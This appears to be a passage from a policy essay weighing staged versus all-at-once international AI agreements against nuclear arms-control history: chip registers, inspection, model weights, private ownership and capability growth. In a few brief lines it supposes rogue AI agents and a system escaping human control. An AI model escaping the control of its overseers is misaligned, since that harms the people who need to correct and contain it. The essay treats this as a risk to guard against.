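The most serious objection is that companies and governments can take all these early steps without slowing AI at all. Companies keep training larger models while evaluators watch, diplomats talk and experts write standards. Amodei estimates that a group of rogue agents could become far more dangerous within six to twelve months. The US-China dialogue took about two months to go from its announcement to a promise of unspecified guardrails. At that pace, the harder steps could easily come too late to prevent the danger.

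Early steps can do harm if they make people feel that governments are dealing with the problem. The 1963 test ban may have given people this feeling about the nuclear arms race. Some politicians don't want to proceed in steps at all. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and could not wait until 2027 to do so.

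The objection applies to some steps more than to others. A register of chips, though it would not stop anyone from training a model, would cut the time governments need to enforce a halt from months to perhaps days. Monitoring devices would do the same. Exchanging testing methods would help a little by giving both countries similar ways to recognise a dangerous model. The understanding on military decisions, whatever its other merits, would not help governments restrain AI development any sooner.

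Chip registers and monitoring devices are also the steps on which the two governments have cooperated least. The American chip rules of November might help unintentionally, since officials who enforce them have to find out where advanced chips are and who rents them. But the United States is collecting that information to hold China back, and China has no reason to provide the same information about its own chips.

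## What carries over from 1946 to AI and what does not

Many AI proposals borrow from nuclear history. MIRI's researchers cite a cap on nuclear tests, the AI Futures Project adapts the idea of mutual destruction, and Ho and colleagues use the IAEA as one starting point. Critics reply that AI is nothing like a bomb. But for the order of steps, overall similarity matters less than whether AI shares the few features of atomic energy that made the order so hard to settle in 1946.

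### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It also collects the usual objections to the analogy: AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one; AI is software and hard to detect; private companies build much of it; experts disagree about the danger; and nobody knows how fast it will develop.

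Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, since the two technologies would need to be very alike only if a nuclear institution were being copied outright. Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help people say precisely how AI differs. People can also learn from that history which approaches are likely to fail. Radical proposals become easier to discuss too, because governments once took equally radical ones seriously.

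She is right, but a warning needs more support than a precedent. One example is enough to show that governments have considered giving up a monopoly, but to predict that a plan will fail as an earlier one did, we need to know why the earlier one failed. Boudreaux and colleagues' *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND study that Hatz summarises, warns that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The study bases this on the Baruch plan, which it says Moscow rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. But Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too, so although the warning is sensible, 1946 is weak evidence for it. The long dispute over Article VI of the NPT is better evidence.

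Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

Zaidi and Dafoe list similarities to AI that made the atomic case worth studying. Officials took the technology seriously as soon as they learned of it, many influential people thought it threatened human survival, and states competed over a complex science that was developing quickly. Their list of differences is longer. In 1946 people had just lived through a catastrophic war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, while the worst accidents AI might cause are still theoretical and can sound far-fetched. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow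 did.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in a way that affects any schedule of restraint. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. Washington and Moscow could agree to cut their arsenals partly because an extra warhead had become nearly worthless to them. AI rivals might not reach such a point, so they might be as tempted to cheat in the tenth year of an agreement as in the first.

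Some scholars want to revive the 1946 idea of an international monopoly. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares such a monopoly with an NPT-style club of AI powers and with verified limits on everyone. Under a monopoly, one international body would control an essential input such as advanced chips, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had the means to build the most powerful systems, without examining what each state was computing. In exchange for this lighter inspection, states would give up some sovereignty.

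Emery-Xu and his co-authors found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because the nuclear powers already had a better weapon, and the Soviet Union broke the convention anyway. The researchers conclude that it is too early to say which option is most feasible. They also ask anyone who proposes verified limits to explain how governments would reach the finished system, and to make sure the major powers would not be worse off than before if it collapsed. The American and Soviet plans of 1946 were both weak on these points.

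### No state is alone in front

When Baruch and Gromyko argued over international control in 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was three years away from testing one. No country has a comparable monopoly on advanced AI. NIPP considers China behind in both models and hardware, though the size of the gap probably depends on which abilities one compares, and Chinese companies already have advanced models of their own.

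Near-parity in AI between the United States and China makes a balanced exchange easier. In 1946 the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had secrets, and nobody could say how much of one was a fair trade for the other. The United States and China could give up the same things on the same day. Both could stop training runs above a certain size, register their chips, and admit inspectors to their largest data centres, so neither would have to give up a unique weapon and hope that the other kept its word.

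This helps a single settlement most, because the main obligations would no longer fall on one side. It also helps staged plans, since the two countries could take equal steps, but it weakens the kind Baruch proposed, in which the leader makes its big sacrifice last.

A small gap also makes it riskier to go first. The United States could have stopped making bombs for six months in 1946 and still had the only ones in the world. If American AI companies alone stopped for that long, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Both sides therefore have to take each step at nearly the same time, which mattered less when the leader was years ahead.

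Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits might be easiest to introduce before one country pulls far ahead or develops abilities it wants to hide. It would be hard to find anything valuable enough to persuade a country with a large lead to give up that lead. On this view, the United States and China should agree on limits soon, while each still has some doubt about who would win.

Hardware is less evenly divided than model quality. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, so the two governments could repeat the 1962 argument about percentages. A freeze on new chips would preserve the American advantage, while an equal ceiling for both countries would remove it. The warning from Boudreaux and colleagues applies to the freeze, and American senators would presumably object to the equal ceiling.

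Parity could also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that if one competitor pulls well ahead, the others may lose hope of catching up, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. A cap on AI development would prevent such a lead. It might hold many competitors just below the limit, each able to cross it quickly, which would raise the chance that one cheats or drops its safety precautions. According to Hatz, Stafford and colleagues also find closely matched rivals particularly dangerous in their model.

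This is a good reason to worry about a long stage under a cap, such as the one in Plan A, where dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It is a weaker reason to let the race continue. Continuing the race would be safer only if one country won by a wide margin and its nuclear-armed rivals accepted the result, and nobody can count on either.

Nuclear weapons change the risks of the transition. James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could properly test such an attack, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them.

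If Fearon is right, a country that was cheated during an AI agreement would still have its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union had no such protection in 1946, and American officials feared having none once they gave up their bombs. The United States and China could therefore risk somewhat larger first steps than Baruch or Gromyko could. But as Karl Mueller writes in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack if it believed, even wrongly, that its rival was about to neutralise its missiles. A nuclear deterrent also would not protect anyone from an AI system that no government controlled.

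### Uranium, chips and copied models

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants built their plan on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient that governments could withhold in the same way, and that computing power is only the closest equivalent. The comparison works better for some parts of the two technologies than for others:

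| Atomic energy | Nearest equivalent in AI | What is different for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Advanced chips | Very few factories make the best chips, but chips give off no radiation and are easy to move |
| Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres | The largest are easy to find, but legal and illegal work can look the same from outside |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone with access can copy them, and the original stays where it was |
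| Bomb designs and engineering | Training methods | Better methods reduce the number of chips a cheat needs |

The third row is the most awkward for a staged plan. Careful accounting may reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the owner has a kilogram less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, admit that releasing weights has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

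Baruch could leave giving up the bombs until a late stage because they would still be there to collect. Model weights cannot be recalled once they are published, so a rule against releasing the most dangerous models has to take effect before anyone builds them. This is a reason to settle everything at once, or at least for governments to make an early, binding promise on release, even if they postpone everything else.

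Knowing where the chips are becomes less useful as researchers develop training methods that do more with fewer of them. The Authority's knowledge of the world's uranium, by contrast, would have improved as its geologists finished their survey. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that progress in AI could make it less effective. If a plan began with chips and left research to a later stage, its first stage could stop working.

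In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI became widely accessible, he would look to the rules for genetic engineering instead. The most powerful systems still need very large data centres, so they meet his conditions for now, but cheaper training could change that during a long transition.

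Inspectors might also see too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. But AI is part of so many other activities that a close look could expose a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear inspectors also have difficulty telling civilian from military use, but they are much less likely to expose other secrets, because an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's air force or its banks, while a data centre might serve both.

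Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies should make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Governments could then check military systems without searching all the civilian ones. That might calm an arms race, but it would do little about superintelligence, because a civilian system that escaped human control would be dangerous even if it were clearly labelled.

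Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, reached a more hopeful conclusion. As Hatz summarises it, the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that governments have handled before, but governments would have to concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a ban on all computing above a set amount is easier to check than a rule that separates good uses from bad ones. The consultants of 1946 had a similar reason for forbidding national uranium mines altogether.

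Some devices, perhaps using cryptography, might let inspectors check whether a country was complying without learning anything else. Another possibility is a digital version of the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon, so that a dangerous training run could start only if both governments approved it. But each government would want to examine such a device before trusting it, and what it learned might help it tamper with the device. Emery-Xu and his co-authors leave open whether anyone can solve this problem.

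NIPP thinks an agreement would be unfair even with inspection. It says Beijing intends to cheat, since American law would make companies in the United States obey the rules while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies did not. NIPP can't know what Beijing intends. But courts, journalists and rival politicians make violations harder to hide in the United States, so American negotiators will want inspectors in China before they accept burdensome limits. Baruch's supporters made much the same argument for putting control before disarmament.

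Verification is therefore one reason to proceed in stages, because governments need time to test their inspection methods on a few data centres before relying on them. But this applies only to inspection and to restraints that can be reversed. A country that halts a training run can restart it if it catches a rival cheating. Nobody can take back released weights, so a promise not to release them should not wait until inspectors are ready.

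### Private companies own the technology

The American government owned the bombs it offered to give up and the plants that made them, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and earn money from them. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, but Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science of AI whatever governments do.

An AI treaty would bind states, which would then have to pass laws binding their companies, so even an all-at-once settlement would begin with a delay. National laws were a minor part of Gromyko's convention, but an AI treaty would rely mainly on them. The United States and China could shorten the delay by passing their laws in advance, with each country's laws taking effect only when the other's did.

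Private ownership of AI makes some early steps easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would accept limits on research by companies more readily than limits on their own. A government may even welcome an outside monitor, because its rivals would believe the monitor more readily than the government about whether its companies are obeying the rules. Amodei's embedded evaluators could develop into something like this. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that governments will leave AI to companies for long, and they call it dangerous to design a system that assumes they will. Inspectors may find it much harder to enter laboratories once the military is involved.

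This favours starting with separate limited steps while companies still do most of the work on AI. The later steps are harder, because companies have time to fight them. A firm that expected to lose its main product in the third step could lobby against it throughout the first two. Under a single settlement, it would fight only once, though very hard.

Export controls show how commercial pressure can weaken an agreement. Emery-Xu and his co-authors note that powerful states and their companies want to sell restricted technology to countries barred from having it, and that this pressure grows as the threat seems to fade. During the Cold War, Western countries strictly controlled exports to communist states. When the Cold War ended, they replaced those controls with weaker ones. An AI agreement that worked well for several years, with no disasters, might lose support in the same way just before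 its hardest stage.

Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic about companies. In the chapter that Kreps and colleagues include, they argue that firms would have good commercial reasons to join an AI cartel, because governments might pay more for approved systems, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets, and help members with the cost of complying.

These rewards could lead companies to accept standards, labels and audits. They would do much less to make companies accept a halt, since a company can't earn a premium on a model it isn't allowed to build. A treaty would meet less resistance if it let companies keep selling their existing models, as MIRI's draft would, but their investors have paid for future models as well. On balance, private ownership favours small steps at the beginning but helps neither approach much after that.

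### How much AI changes during one stage

The American outline of 1962 included three-year stages. A bomb that could destroy a city at the start of one of these stages could still destroy a city at the end, even if engineers had built better bombs in the meantime. But a government that signs an AI agreement can't assume the danger from AI will stay the same for three years.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year stage and grows by a factor of 64.

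The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave about three months for the period since 2024, but about seven months for the whole period since 2019:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
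| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |

METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. If a two-year stage began with a 16-hour model and the horizon kept doubling every four months, the stage would end with a model that could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work.

There are good reasons not to take that number literally. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can't show whether the newest models are still on the trend. The tests are mainly software tasks with clear goals, and many real jobs are messier. A model that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work. A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, because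 the model might cross a dangerous threshold after one doubling or still not have crossed one after all six.

The calculation also assumes that companies keep training new models. Speed is therefore a strong argument against a long first stage of only talks, reports and shared standards, because the technology keeps changing while governments prepare. The atomic talks went on for more than three years before the Soviet test, and at the four-month rate, AI horizons would double nine times in that period. Speed is a much weaker argument against stages that follow a halt. If the first step stopped the largest training runs, better methods and smaller experiments would continue, but progress would slow and governments could spend longer on the later steps.

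Speed creates difficulties for a single settlement too. Negotiators who fix every obligation at the start can only use what they know that year, and a limit on computing power that seems cautious when they sign could be far too loose three years later. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the general problem that governments may misjudge a technology's risks if they regulate it early, but if they wait, it may already belong to people who are less willing to accept rules. An AI treaty would therefore need a quick way to change its numerical limits, and the parties would have to trust whoever changed them. This would bring back some of the discretion that a single settlement is supposed to remove.

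Sarah Kreps questions whether slowing down is safer. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). During that period, governments would not know what their rivals could do and might miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. If so, a staged slowdown would prolong the most dangerous years.

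Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the next chapter. He writes that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems improve. He forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

Brundage's argument is stronger. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but competitors who think they are close to a decisive advantage have a strong incentive to hide their progress. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty that worries her without anyone having to go faster. Kreps does identify a risk that supporters of slow agreements tend to overlook. A pause with poor inspection could leave each government guessing for years about what the other was doing in secret.
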